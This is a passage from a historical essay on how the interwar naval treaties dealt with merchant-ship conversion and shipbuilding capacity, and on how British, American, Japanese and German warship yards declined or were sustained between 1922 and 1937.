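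Other delegations had the same concern. On December 30 the conference's naval committee discussed limiting cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. *Washington Conference*, a dispatch in the New Zealand online newspaper archive Papers Past, reports that Admiral Kato Tomosaburo of Japan agreed, but suggested that the committee also consider large merchant ships if the limits were to be effective. The chairman called the matter most important but postponed it. According to another report in the archive, the French delegation was likely to ask for a definition of a merchant ship, to stop owners from turning large, fast vessels into cruisers in a war. Article XIV only partly met these concerns, because it restricted what owners could do to a ship before a war but not what kind of ship they could build.

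The ban on making parts in advance was the more ambitious idea. Paragraph 12(g) covered the hulls, engines and ordnance of capital ships, and paragraph 26(i) repeated the rule for smaller warships. If a country had to authorize a ship before starting its gun mountings and armor, and had to report the authorization promptly, its rivals would have had warning from the start of the slowest work. The ban targeted the kind of stockpiling the British had feared from Krupp in 1908.

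The proposal would have been hard to enforce because it did not provide for inspectors, and a gun works had lawful reasons to make heavy guns and mountings, such as replacing worn barrels or arming coastal forts. The powers did not adopt it, and the treaty text on ibiblio, an online archive, has no such rule. They did keep a duty to report. According to the copy in the National Library of New Zealand, each power had to tell the others promptly which capital ships and aircraft carriers it intended to replace and when its government had authorized the new ones. A rival would therefore learn when a government had approved a battleship, but not whether its guns had already been made.

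Paragraph 15 exempted vessels "readily convertible from merchant vessels" from the agreement, along with tugs, supply ships and minesweepers. This seems at first to contradict the clause on merchant ships. But the Americans had proposed a combined total for cruisers, destroyers and flotilla leaders (large destroyers that led groups of smaller ones) of 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, and 270,000 for Japan. Without an exemption, the powers would have had to decide which liners and freighters counted toward those totals. New ships could also be exempt, within limits of 3,000 tons, 15 knots and four 5-inch guns. The powers failed to agree on totals for smaller warships in 1922, so the exemption had no purpose until 1930, when they set totals and brought back a similar exemption for auxiliaries.

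The Americans did not try to limit aircraft, explaining in a note in their proposal that limits were not practicable because special types of commercial aircraft could easily be converted into naval ones. Gamble relates that David Lloyd George, the British Prime Minister, agreed because civil and military aviation were so closely connected. Battleships were much easier to limit because no merchant ship resembled one and their parts came from a handful of specialist firms. The powers were most successful in limiting the weapons that had least in common with civilian goods.

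The American plan's clause on foreign orders would have barred yards in the three countries from building warships for other navies, so the specialist firms would have lost their export business at the same time as most of their orders at home. The treaty let them continue to export, which gave them one way to keep their plant in use.

### American building capacity as bargaining power

The treaty did not count building capacity, but capacity influenced its ratios. Hughes proposed that Japan have 60 percent of the American or British capital ship tonnage. The Japanese navy regarded 70 percent as the minimum.

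Hughes wanted to use each country's existing strength and would not discuss its needs, because he expected such a discussion to be "endless and inconclusive". In a telegram published by the U.S. State Department as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan*, he wrote that Japan's existing strength was nearer to 50 percent than to 60, and that the Americans had offered 60 to be generous. His figures counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work already done on them.

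This method favored the United States, which had fifteen capital ships under construction and had already spent more than $330 million on them. Some were over 80 percent complete. Japan's naval experts objected to counting ships that could not yet fight and to leaving out battleships built before the dreadnoughts. The Americans recalculated and raised Japan's share from 49 percent to about 58 percent, but still counted the unfinished ships. Hughes told the French ambassador on December 5 that this construction was obviously part of American naval strength, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921).

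The conference came closest to counting shipbuilding capacity when it counted unfinished ships. Hughes's method treated a half-finished battleship as half a battleship, but it left out empty slips where more could be built.

Empty slips still mattered because they affected what would happen if the talks failed. In his telegram, Hughes described the alternatives as "either competition in production or stopping where we are". President Warren Harding said more bluntly that "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it" (quoted in Costlow (2022), *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, an essay from a defense policy institute). On December 1, Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, warned Kato that if Japan caused the conference to fail, the United States would surely start a large building program and leave Japan worse off.

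Kato, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, had asked the navy's leaders in Tokyo what to do. In their reply, which Costlow quotes, they still considered 70 percent absolutely mandatory but thought it imperative that the conference succeed. They warned that if it broke up because Japan insisted on its ratio, a more intense building race would follow, and "it is obvious that the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically." They therefore accepted a lower figure as unavoidable.

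Kato told colleagues that Japan's national strength was vastly inferior to that of Britain and the United States, so Japan would benefit from holding them to a fixed ratio, even one that put it third. In an unlimited race, Japan might have fallen well below 60 percent. Under the treaty, the United States had to leave much of its greater capacity unused, at least for capital ships.

Some of Kato's officers disagreed. Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, the delegation's senior naval adviser and no relation, continued to press for 70 percent. On the day Japan accepted 60, a witness saw him in tears, shouting that as far as he was concerned the war with America had started. In return, the United States agreed not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, a pledge that excluded Hawaii, and Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted it to scrap.

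Costlow calls the conference a prime example of capacity bringing rivals to negotiate. The navy's reply supports this, but American building capacity was not the only pressure on Japan. Even before the conference met, Kato had wanted to give up Japan's current program, the eight-eight fleet, because he saw no chance of completing it. According to a Japanese historian cited by Gamble, the battle fleet took a third of the national budget in 1921. It is also uncertain how much the United States would have built, since Congress wanted to cut naval spending. Japanese leaders were judging what American yards could do if Congress paid for it, much as British attachés had once judged German yards.

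Britain tried the same tactic with ships that existed only on paper. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, the Admiralty formally ordered four very large capital ships of the G3 design a few weeks before the conference, although the Treasury had no intention of paying for them. The Cabinet's guidance to its delegation referred to a construction program "to be used for bargaining", and the final accounts included the four ships in the tonnage that Britain was scrapping.

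Capacity also affected who took part in the early talks. When the French ambassador complained that his country had been left out, Hughes answered that France was in a different position because of the war. He said that the United States, Britain and Japan could continue competitive building, and that nothing could be done until those three had agreed.

### The dispute over the building holiday

The British naval experts readily accepted the proposed number of capital ships but objected to the ten-year pause in building them, which the delegates called a naval holiday. Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the Royal Navy, pointed out that Britain had already had a five-year holiday, because during the war it had put off heavy ships to build anti-submarine vessels. He wrote that this "almost broke the armament firms of the Country". Another ten years would require a large government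 subsidy, which would cancel the savings.

His staff set out the argument in a memorandum on November 13. When the holiday ended, several governments would want to replace their old ships at once, but the plant would have decayed. They would have to revive the armor mills, gun works and other specialist firms at great cost, then build as many as six ships at a time for six or seven years, after which the work would stop again. The staff recommended building at a low and steady rate instead.

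The staff also claimed that steady building would leave each country with less capacity to build warships. Two docks in constant use could produce about as much in a twenty-year cycle as six docks that worked for seven years and then stood empty. The arithmetic is right, since the totals are 40 and 42 years of dock use. A country with two busy docks would also have less spare capacity to expand suddenly than one with six docks, four or more of them idle. The staff thought this would make the powers trust one another more.

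This argument, unusual for a navy, treated shipbuilding capacity as something an agreement could reduce indirectly, through the timing of orders, without anyone having to count slips or inspect factories. But the Admiralty also had an interest in new ships. It consulted the main arms manufacturers, who would have received the orders, and then endorsed a program of two ships every three years as the best way to limit subsidies and unemployment.

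The replacement schedule gave the experts a stronger case. Under the American plan, Britain would have had to lay down fourteen capital ships between 1932 and 1934. Beatty told the delegation that British industry could not build fourteen at once even in 1921, before any further decline. Balfour later calculated that the three largest navies together would have to begin 27 within two years. The Americans were also worried, because the schedule was uneven. According to Papers Past's *Smaller Navies*, Britain's ships were older, so when building resumed it could start twelve replacements, against four for the United States and one for Japan.

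Lloyd George rejected steady building. He told the delegation that a complete halt was the "sovereign virtue" of the plan, because existing fleets could not become obsolete if nobody was building better battleships. He considered this worth far more than keeping the armament plants moderately busy, and worth the trouble of expanding them suddenly afterward. If Britain had to preserve the plants, he preferred to pay a subsidy.

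Balfour objected that a subsidy would be expensive and that a later government might stop paying it. Other countries might take their naval plants into state ownership and maintain them through the holiday, so that in ten years they could build faster than Britain. A halt would therefore reduce latent capacity most where private firms owned the specialized plant and depended on orders to stay open.

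Part of the disagreement was about whether the battleship had much of a future. Lloyd George doubted it, and in a later message he suggested that within ten years, progress in aircraft, submarines, torpedoes and shells might make it impossible to build a capital ship that could survive. A government that believed this had little reason to pay for factories that made 16-inch guns. The naval experts considered those factories essential because they believed Britain would need more battleships.

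The argument became bitter. On December 10 the Foreign Secretary, Lord Curzon, cabled Balfour, suggesting that British and American admirals were working together to defeat their governments' wishes. Beatty replied that the suggestion had "no foundation in fact". Balfour answered that the US Navy Secretary had already noticed problems with the holiday and that he had approved the discussions himself.

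Because Japan kept its new ship, *Mutsu*, the Americans insisted on finishing two of theirs, and Britain had nothing as modern to match them. Balfour asked to build two of the G3 ships. Hughes refused because they were too large, but agreed as a compromise that Britain could build two ships of 35,000 tons if it scrapped four older ones. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet on strategy, had already welcomed the idea of two new ships, partly because they would provide work on the Clyde and the Tyne. Papers Past reported the final terms as a ten-year holiday with exceptions for the ships named in the agreement. Two ships in ten years was far below the rate the Admiralty had wanted, and did not prevent a serious loss of plant later.

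### The League's debate on war potential

The League of Nations, the international organization founded after the First World War, sought to limit armies and air forces as well as navies. In December 1925 its Council created a Preparatory Commission to plan a world disarmament conference. The commission first met in Geneva in May 1926. The United States took part, although it did not belong to the League.

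The Council asked the commission whether governments could limit a country's ultimate war strength, or only the forces it kept in peacetime. It also asked whether governments should assign a military value to merchant fleets when comparing their navies.

France wanted the commission to take account of what delegates called war potential, meaning the population, industry and resources that a state could turn to war. The French delegate, Joseph Paul-Boncour, had Germany in mind. The Treaty of Versailles had cut the German army to 100,000 men, but Germany still had a much larger population than France and more heavy industry. If the two countries had equal armies in peacetime, Germany could expect to have the stronger army after some months of war. The French therefore argued that a country with less war potential should be allowed larger standing forces.

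Britain's delegate Viscount Cecil and the Americans replied that a treaty could not limit industry. No government would accept a ceiling on its steelworks or its population, and a treaty could deal only with forces that existed in peacetime. The French principle would also have worked against Britain and the United States, which had small armies and very large industries.

Their reply was a stronger argument against limiting industry than against taking it into account. France could accept that Germany would keep its factories and still ask for a larger army to compensate. But governments had no agreed way to decide how many soldiers a steelworks was worth, or how many cruisers a shipyard was. Even the British Admiralty, studying one industry in one country before 1914, had greatly overestimated German output. Governments negotiating over their own security would have had good reason to dispute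 such estimates.

The commission accepted that limiting ultimate war strength was not practicable, and confined its plans to peacetime armaments. In December 1930 it completed a draft convention with limits on troops, warships, military aircraft and spending. It left the figures blank for the disarmament conference to fill in, so France could still raise its war potential argument there. The draft itself had no formula for war potential.

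The draft did have some narrow rules on civilian equipment. It repeated the Washington ban on preparing merchant ships for war but raised the limit for deck stiffening to guns of 6.1 inches. Governments would also refrain from requiring military features in civil aircraft. As at Washington, the negotiators found it easier to restrict preparations for conversion than to limit the civilian ships and aircraft themselves.

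### Liners and six-inch guns at Geneva

A separate naval conference opened in Geneva on June 20, 1927, to deal with the smaller warships that the Washington treaty had not limited in total tonnage. Only the United States, Britain and Japan took part. According to the U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings' *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927), the Americans wanted to apply the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, with a fixed tonnage for each class.

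The British did not accept that cruisers could be treated like battleships. In 1921 the Committee of Imperial Defence had already told the delegation in Washington that Britain's need for cruisers depended on the length and variety of its sea routes, not on how many cruisers other countries had. The navy then had 322,000 tons of smaller warships for work with the battle fleet and another 180,000 tons to protect trade. In 1927 Britain wanted many cruisers and hoped to afford them by keeping most of them small, with 6-inch guns. The United States had fewer overseas bases and preferred large, long-range cruisers with 8-inch guns.

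British merchant ships made this disagreement worse. Under the Washington treaty, owners could stiffen the decks of their liners for 6-inch guns. If the powers limited most cruisers to 6-inch guns, an armed liner could carry guns of the same caliber as a cruiser. Britain had many more fast liners than the United States, so the Americans feared that Britain would arm them and gain an advantage soon after a war began, even if the two cruiser fleets started equal. Cruisers with 8-inch guns would outrange the liners and reduce this advantage.

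The British thought they needed more cruisers to protect their large merchant fleet. The Americans thought Britain should have fewer, or at least that the United States should have more powerful ones, because some of the British merchant ships could themselves serve as cruisers.

Admiral John Jellicoe, who had commanded the main British fleet for the first half of the First World War, replied that armed liners were no match for a cruiser. The quick loss of the German armed liner *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse* to a regular cruiser in 1914 was good evidence for his view.

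The treaties widened the gap between liners and cruisers. They limited the size of warships and the caliber and number of their guns, so designers put more effort into quality, according to an article in Maritime History of the Great Lakes. As a result, a navy could no longer produce a fairly satisfactory general-purpose cruiser by mounting a few guns on a fast passenger ship.

However, the article notes that such a ship might be valuable for detached duties that would otherwise occupy a real cruiser. This was the better argument for the American position, since the British liners on the northern blockade in 1915 had been useful without having to defeat cruisers. Jellicoe's answer was sound for a battle between the two types of ship, but it did not show that a large reserve of liners had no effect on the balance between two navies.

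The negotiators could have tried to count each liner as a fraction of a cruiser, but the fraction would have depended on the task. A liner might replace a cruiser on a quiet patrol but be worth almost nothing against one in battle. The conference broke up on August 4 without an agreement, partly because of the dispute over merchant ships but mainly because the British and Americans could not settle the number and size of their cruisers.

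The United States and Britain reached a compromise in London in 1930. The limits on the two types of cruiser totaled 323,500 tons for the United States and 339,000 tons for the British Empire, with no deduction for British liners.

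## What happened to the shipyards under the treaties, 1922–1936

The treaties did not restrict the shipyards, but the yards declined without orders. Between 1922 and 1936 Britain lost much of its capacity to build warships, as the Admiralty's staff had warned in 1921. A 1922 estimate of Britain's latent capacity would have been badly out of date by 1936.

### Two slumps at once

Merchant shipbuilding collapsed before the Washington conference met. In 1919 and 1920 owners had rushed to replace their wartime losses, and British yards had about 200 more slips than in 1913. *Warshipbuilding on the Clyde, 1889-1939* (Peebles, 1986) uses the accounts of the Clyde warship firms to show how quickly the boom ended. Owners began to suspend or cancel orders in the winter of 1920–21. By May 1921 John Brown had stopped work on both liners it was building for Cunard, and by the autumn Yarrow had closed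 its yard for a time.

In October the Admiralty ordered the four G3 battlecruisers, three of them from Clyde yards. The firms saw these orders as a rescue and expected more to follow. A month later the government suspended the orders, and under the treaty it canceled them. The Clyde lost work for about 18,000 men. According to Miller, British yards held naval orders worth nearly £12 million before the negotiations and £721,000 six months after the signing.

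Few naval orders replaced them. Between 1922 and 1931 British yards began two battleships and nineteen cruisers, but only nine of the cruisers went to private firms. The Admiralty had to pay the state dockyards' overheads whether or not they were busy, so it gave them the other ten. From 1920 until rearmament began in 1936, Britain launched an average of less than 20,000 tons of warships a year, compared with 135,000 tons a year in the five years before the First World War.

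The warship firms could not make up the difference with merchant ships. A typical cargo ship that cost more than £250,000 in 1920 sold for less than £60,000 in 1926. Yards that built only freighters had lower overheads and could work at these prices for longer. The contracts that John Brown began up to May 1920 left a margin of about 19 percent of the price after labor and materials. On those it began between November 1922 and March 1925, the price did not even cover those costs. Two cruisers that Australia ordered in the spring of 1925 brought the margin back to nearly 17 percent.

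Some firms tried other products. Yarrow did well with boilers for use on land, which often made up more than half of its output. Beardmore, a steel and arms company with a large naval yard at Dalmuir on the Clyde, made cars, motorcycles, aircraft and diesel engines. It also spent £241,499 on a locomotive department, which lost money in every year but one from 1923.

Unemployment among shipyard workers rose from 12 percent in 1921 to 35 percent in the next two years and 37 percent in 1926, according to *British shipbuilding equipment renewal and Naval production in the interwar period* (Ohta, 2021). It reached about 60 percent in 1932, at the bottom of the world depression.

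### The price-fixing group

In February 1926 the heads of the main warship firms met at the Hotel Cecil in London. Their group of fifteen firms became known as the Warshipbuilders' Committee. They feared that most of the firms would go out of business if they kept underbidding each other for a handful of contracts.

The firms began with destroyers, which all of them could build. They drew names from a hat to decide the order in which they would win contracts, and added about 10 percent to the estimated cost, plus 1 percent to cover the losing firms' bidding expenses. In 1930 they extended the arrangement to cruisers, aircraft carriers and other large ships, and brought in Harland & Wolff of Belfast after stressing the need for "absolute secrecy". By 1932 they were using code names for the firms.

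Miller found an example of the later method in the bids for new engines for the battleship *Warspite*. The firms shared their cost estimates, which averaged £407,920, and set the winning price 10 percent higher, at about £448,700. Fairfield and Vickers bid £463,000 and £471,000 and lost, as planned. Because the price depended on the average, a firm with low costs made more profit when its turn came to win.

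Historians disagree about what the Admiralty knew. Peebles writes that it helped draw up the destroyer rota in November 1926. Lewis Johnman and Hugh Murphy think it knew nothing until a royal commission on the arms trade took evidence in 1935. Miller thinks the Admiralty probably helped with the first rota, or at least tolerated it, to keep the firms in business, but did not know how far they later extended it. Miller's account seems the most likely, but it rests on a few fire-damaged files. Other members' archives contain no trace of the group, and Miller suspects that they destroyed their papers.

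The group did little for profits at first. John Brown lost almost £10,000 on two destroyers from the early rota, though it made £87,000 on a similar pair four years later. By sharing out the work, the firms kept more yards open than competition would have, at the navy's expense. But they could not create new orders, and the price agreements did not help a gun works or armor mill with nothing to make.

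### Closing yards for good

Beardmore was the first of the large warship builders to fail. From 1920 to 1927 it built 197,000 tons of merchant ships, not much less than the 223,000 tons built by its rival John Brown. But its Dalmuir shipyard lost £545,598 in the four years to December 1927. The yard received its only cruiser order of the decade in 1926, which Peebles considers too little and too late. The Bank of England put about £750,000 into the company and took control of it, but could not stop the losses.

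In 1930 the Bank sold the yard to National Shipbuilders Security, a company that 46 shipbuilding firms had just set up to reduce the industry's capacity. Under its chairman, the Clyde shipbuilder Sir James Lithgow, the company bought yards, stripped them and resold the land on condition that nobody build ships there, typically for forty years. It paid for this with loans and a levy of 1 percent on its members' contracts. Dalmuir cost it £209,000, although the scrap was worth barely £30,000. The purchase removed thirteen berths that could in theory produce more than 100,000 gross tons of ships a year.

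By January 1932 the company had closed 82 berths with a capacity of 491,000 tons. By 1936, according to Ohta, it had closed 216 of Britain's 800 or so berths, with a capacity of 1.4 million tons.

The owners were deliberately destroying latent capacity. They feared that an idle yard would reopen as soon as trade improved and take orders from the other yards, whereas a navy would want it to be able to reopen in a war. The same people could hold both views. In 1926 Sir Alexander Kennedy, the chairman of Fairfield, publicly asked the country to pay for spare naval capacity as a "wise insurance". Four years later he was a director of National Shipbuilders Security, which began by demolishing one of the largest naval yards on the Clyde.

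Even so, the number of berths closed overstates the loss. In 1930 British yards could build about 4 million gross tons of merchant ships a year but launched 1.47 million. They still had more berths than they could fill after all the closures. Trained men and specialized machinery were much harder to replace than berths.

The best-known closure was Palmers at Jarrow, on the Tyne. Palmers had built warships since the nineteenth century, but between 1922 and 1931 it received one cruiser order. It collapsed in 1933. Vickers-Armstrong took over part of the business, and National Shipbuilders Security bought the Jarrow yard in 1934 and closed it. Jarrow had depended on the yard for most of its work, and in October 1936 about 200 men from the town walked to London to ask for jobs. By then rearmament had begun, and other yards on the Tyne were receiving naval orders.

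### The survey of 1933

British governments had planned since 1919 on the assumption that there would be no major war for ten years. Japan's invasion of Manchuria in September 1931 made this hard to defend, and the cabinet dropped the assumption in March 1932. Ramsay MacDonald, the Prime Minister, then asked for a report comparing the private arms industry with its position before the First World War. In March 1933 supply planners listed twelve companies that had been important in 1914 and described what had become of them. Miller reproduces the list:

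| Company in 1914 | Position in 1933 |
|---|---|
| Coventry Ordnance Works | Closed |
| London Small Arms | Closed |
| Darlington Forge | Closed |
| Armstrong Whitworth | Taken over by Vickers |
| Birmingham Small Arms | No arms work |
| John Brown | No longer made gun forgings |
| Cammell Laird | Capacity greatly reduced |
| Beardmore | A nucleus only, with small orders for naval guns |
| Firth | Small orders for shells |
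| Hadfield | Small orders for shells |
| Projectile Company | Almost no orders |
| Vickers | The only firm able to take large orders of every kind |

The Controller of the Navy, Rear Admiral Charles Forbes, who was responsible for its ships and equipment, reported separately that he expected private firms to supply 95 percent of the fleet's hulls in a war, 98 percent of its engines, 70 percent of its guns, and all of its armor and gun mountings. Since the First World War the navy had lost only one of its suppliers of hulls and engines, but it had lost two of its five armor makers, two of its four gun makers, and two of its three makers of gun mountings.

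Two events had left Vickers-Armstrong as the only maker of heavy turrets. The Coventry works, which a group of shipbuilders had set up to compete with Vickers and Armstrong, closed in the mid-1920s. Soon afterward Armstrong, weakened by years of poor results, merged with Vickers. The merger itself destroyed no machinery and may have saved some, but it left the navy without a second supplier if work fell behind. The German navy had had the same problem with armor before 1914.

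The planners had a reason to stress the damage because they wanted the cabinet to pay to repair it. They also made the decline look steep by comparing against 1914, when the firms were working at full capacity in the naval race with Germany. Two of the twelve companies made rifles, so their fate did not affect the fleet. But the closures were easy to check, and Forbes's count of suppliers showed the same pattern. The losses were worst among the firms that were already the bottleneck.

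A count of firms also goes out of date quickly. The planners' list of eleven hull builders from that same month still included Palmers.

### How the skills were lost

In 1920 Admiral Beatty warned that specially skilled workers were already dispersing, and that the longer the navy waited, the harder they would be to find. In 1922 John Brown took orders for two small cable ships, largely to keep its best and longest-serving workers. But by November 1924, less than three years after the treaty was signed, the yard had broken up its main squad of ironworkers because it had no work for the men who set heavy frames and plates. The best of them had gone to Beardmore to build an Italian liner, and John Brown's managers worried that they would leave the district when it was finished.

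A shipyard squad was hard to replace because its members had learned to work together and training was slow, with a riveter serving a five-year apprenticeship. Yards with no work took on few apprentices, so a gap in orders in the 1920s meant a shortage of experienced men in the 1930s. According to Ohta, shipyard jobs fell from 169,000 in 1921 to 42,000 in 1935. Some of the men who left could have come back, but by then many were older or had settled in other trades.

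The smallest and most specialized teams were the most vulnerable. Even in the 1920s, the heavy guns for the battleships *Nelson* and *Rodney* arrived late because there were too few people to design and make the mountings. The works had to bring back retired employees to teach younger ones who had never made such equipment. The firms still had the machines, and the largest naval building program in British history had ended only a few years earlier.

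The Admiralty knew this and tried to keep the essential plant alive. Sir Ernle Chatfield, Controller from 1925 to 1928, wrote of the importance of "retaining latent strength for some future danger". His department had several ways of doing so:

- In 1923 it agreed to pay armor makers an allowance, limited to what would keep three firms going.
- In 1924 it asked for an extra £5 million for naval work, but the Treasury cut the sum by two-thirds and would not renew it.
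- In 1925 Chatfield arranged to pay steel firms above the normal price for small armor orders, to cover the cost of idle plant.
- It divided the few orders for gun forgings between Vickers, Armstrong and Beardmore.

Chatfield kept the armor agreement as quiet as he could, but the government's auditors discovered it the next year, and the Treasury objected. The agreement ended after the Admiralty paid £60,000 in 1929, when it ordered no armor. The scheme was meant to maintain idle plant, though the payment looked like waste in the accounts. In 1933 Britain still had three armor makers, the number the 1923 allowance was meant to preserve. This is some evidence that the subsidies worked, although the firms also made other steel and might have survived without them. Turret makers had no comparable arrangement, and one was left.

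Some capacity improved during these years. A welded hull weighed about 10 percent less than a riveted one. This saving mattered under treaty limits on tonnage, so from 1930 the Admiralty pressed its builders to weld. John Brown installed its first welding station in 1932. It later bought a crane made available by the closure of other yards, and used it with new welding equipment to build *Southampton*. The yard kept riveting its merchant ships. Shipowners distrusted welding, and the riveters' and boilermakers' unions resisted it as a threat to their trades. The surviving warship yards were therefore better equipped in some respects than in 1922, but few workers in the rest of the industry learned to weld.

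### American, Japanese and German yards

The planners who reported in 1933 also concluded that no foreign power, apart from the countries defeated in the war, had less capacity to make munitions than in 1914. Italy had about thirty warships under construction, as many as Britain, partly because its yards had beaten British yards to foreign orders. Two of the Italian orders were for large, complex ships, and Britain had no such orders.

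The comparison with 1914 is misleading for the United States, whose shipyards had grown enormously during the war and then lost most of their work. They launched about 4 million gross tons of merchant ships in 1919, less than 200,000 a year from 1922 to 1929, and only about 11,000 in 1933. The government had so many surplus wartime freighters that shipowners hardly needed new ones. The navy had so many wartime destroyers that it laid down no more until 1932, and it began no new cruisers between the treaty and 1926. The Cramp yard in Philadelphia, which had built battleships, stopped building ships in 1927.

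The United States had let its yards run down further than the treaties required, but it began rebuilding them with public money while the treaties were still in force. In June 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt assigned $238 million of emergency spending to 32 warships, mainly to create jobs. The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 then authorized enough ships to bring the navy up to its treaty limits. The Merchant Marine Act of 1936 supported merchant yards by allowing the government to pay much of the difference between American and foreign building costs.

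Japan kept its naval yards much busier than Britain did. Between 1922 and 1932 it built twelve cruisers with 8-inch guns. Two private yards, Mitsubishi at Nagasaki and Kawasaki at Kobe, built four each. In Britain, seven private firms shared nine cruiser orders over almost the same period. Japan had fewer large warship yards to support, so a modest program could keep their teams together. British planners reported in 1933 that the Japanese navy owned twelve factories, no longer needed foreign suppliers, and would soon be exporting.

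Japan also supported merchant building earlier than Britain did. In 1932 it began paying owners to replace old ships, aiming to scrap 400,000 gross tons and build 200,000. The new freighters had to make at least 13.5 knots, which made them more useful to the navy. Launchings rose from about 54,000 gross tons in 1932 to nearly 300,000 in 1936. Britain adopted a similar scheme in 1935, also with two tons scrapped for each ton built. It produced orders for 186,000 gross tons, but these went mostly to cargo-ship builders around Sunderland and did little for the warship yards.

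Germany had the strictest limits. Under the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, it could keep six old battleships, six light cruisers and a few small ships. It could replace a battleship only with one of 10,000 tons or less, and it could have no submarines. But its merchant yards were free to compete, and they did so successfully. In 1925 a British shipping line ordered five motor ships from a Hamburg yard because the price was £300,000 lower than in Britain. German yards launched about 380,000 gross tons of merchant ships in 1928, roughly 40,000 in 1933 and 380,000 again in 1936.

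German shipbuilders also preserved their skill in submarine design, which the treaty threatened most directly. In 1922 several of them, including Krupp's yard at Kiel, set up an office in the Netherlands to design submarines for foreign navies, including those of Turkey and Finland. This work kept the designers in practice, and German crews and engineers gained experience by testing the boats. A foreign observer would still have found no submarines in German yards before 1935. In June of that year, the same month that Britain agreed to let Germany have submarines, a yard in Kiel launched the country's first since the war.

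### Treaties, budgets and trade

Historians of British shipbuilding give different weight to the causes of its decline. Paxton (2017), in *An examination of the decline of shipbuilding on the North-East Coast*, argues that the decline began before the First World War and intensified afterward. Britain's share of world merchant output fell from about 61 percent in 1910–14 to 41 percent in 1920–24, and recovered only to 51 percent in the later 1920s. Peebles, who studied the Clyde's warship firms, attributes their financial trouble mainly to a shortage of naval orders. These views are compatible, because most yards built no warships in peacetime. The freighter berths that National Shipbuilders Security bought up were empty because of trade conditions, and the naval treaties had little to do with it.

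The shortage of naval orders was not necessarily an effect of the treaties, however. The navy's budget fell from £156.5 million in 1919–20 to £80.8 million in 1921–22, before the treaty could have had much effect, as the country demobilized and tried to pay its war debts. It fell to £56.2 million the next year and stayed between £52 million and £60 million for the rest of the decade.

Cruiser orders are the best test of whether the treaties or the budget left the yards short of work, because until 1930 no treaty limited how many cruisers Britain could build. In 1924 the Admiralty wanted at least 46 new ones within ten years. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, thought a war with Japan very unlikely and opposed the cost, and almost the whole cabinet agreed with him. After senior naval officers threatened to resign, the government settled on seven cruisers over two years. The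 yards that could have built the others went short of work because of the budget.

The treaties mattered much more for turrets and heavy armor, because the works that made them depended on battleship orders, which the treaties almost stopped. But the effect in the 1920s was probably smaller than the canceled orders suggest. Most of Britain's large ships had entered service between 1915 and 1917, and Miller doubts that the navy would have replaced them before the 1930s. The Treasury had not meant to pay for the four battlecruisers either. However, without a treaty the United States and Japan would probably have finished more of their new battleships, and a British government would have found it hard not to respond.

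The London treaty of 1930 may have harmed these works more than the Washington treaty, because it extended the pause in battleship building just as the turret and armor makers were running out of other work. Even without it, Britain probably would not have built many battleships during a financial crisis. In 1931 almost nine-tenths of the berths in the naval yards were empty, and shipbuilders asked the First Lord of the Admiralty, A. V. Alexander, to bring forward later orders. He told Parliament in March that he could not, because of the country's finances and because it would prejudice the disarmament negotiations.

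## How planners of the 1930s estimated what a shipyard could build

By 1937 Japan had left the naval treaties and was telling other governments very little about its new warships, so those governments tried to estimate what Japanese shipyards could build. The calculation was simple enough to do on paper, but the result depended heavily on a few assumptions.

### The American report on Japanese yards

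On February 15, 1937, the American naval attaché in Tokyo sent Washington a report on the naval and merchant yards in Japan that could build ships of more than 1,000 tons. For each yard he listed the length of every building slip and drydock, which limited the size of ship it could hold. He assumed that a battleship took three years to build, a cruiser two and a half, and a destroyer or submarine one to one and a half. These times limited how often a yard could start a new ship, and he used them to calculate the greatest displacement tonnage of warships that each yard could produce in a year under peacetime conditions.

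The Mitsubishi yard at Nagasaki, for example, had six slips, the longest 806 feet, according to Warshipsresearch's *Shipbuilding, docking and repair facilities at Mitsubishi, Nagasaki, Japan in February 1937* (2024), a transcription from the US National Archives. The same website has the attaché's entries for Uraga, Fujinagata, Uchida, Harada and Hashimoto.

| Yard | Slips | Length of slips (feet) | Warships a year (tons) |
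|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsubishi, Nagasaki | 6 | 418 to 806 | 100,000 |
| Uraga | 6 | 450 to 600 | 70,000 |
| Fujinagata | 6 | 184 to 378 | 40,000 |
| Uchida | 3 | 430 to 470 | 12,000 |
| Harada | 3 | 180 to 350 | 10,000 |
| Hashimoto | 2 | 240 to 300 | 5,000 |

Two larger yards appear in other Warshipsresearch transcriptions. The attaché estimated that one, with a 1,000-foot slip, could build 120,000 tons a year, and that the other could build 130,000, although none of its five slips was longer than 600 feet. Together, these eight yards could supposedly build 487,000 tons of warships a year.

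The report had gaps. The attaché knew of two slips at Tochi but not their dimensions, and he gave no tonnage. Three of the slips he counted at Uraga belonged to a branch yard that an earthquake had reportedly damaged in 1923. He recorded that the navy yard at Port Arthur, in Manchuria, did only repairs.

### From slips to tons

An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose a country has two slips, each long enough for a 35,000-ton battleship, and needs three years to build one. If each ship stays on its slip for all three years, the country finishes two ships, or 70,000 tons, every three years. That is about 23,300 tons a year. The general rule is:

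yearly tonnage = number of slips × tons per ship ÷ years each ship occupies a slip

But yards launched battleships long before finishing them. If each hull leaves the slip after 18 months and spends another 18 months fitting out, the country's two slips allow about 46,700 tons a year. This is double the earlier estimate, even though each ship still takes three years to build.

Now suppose the country's only turret works can make the gun mountings for one battleship a year. The slips can still launch four hulls every three years, but only three of them will get guns, so output is limited to 35,000 tons a year. If the works needs two years for each set of mountings, output falls to 17,500 tons a year, which is below the first estimate.

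The slowest stage therefore sets the yard's output. With two slips and one set of mountings a year, time on the slip limits output only if it is longer than two years. If it is shorter, a third slip or a faster launch would only add to the hulls waiting for guns. An observer who measured both slips accurately but knew nothing about the turret works could misjudge the yard's output by a factor of more than two.

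On the faster schedule, the country launches a battleship from each slip every 18 months and has four under construction at any time, two on the slips and two afloat. Besides the slips, it needs berths for fitting out the two afloat and roughly twice as many workers as when it had only two ships under construction.

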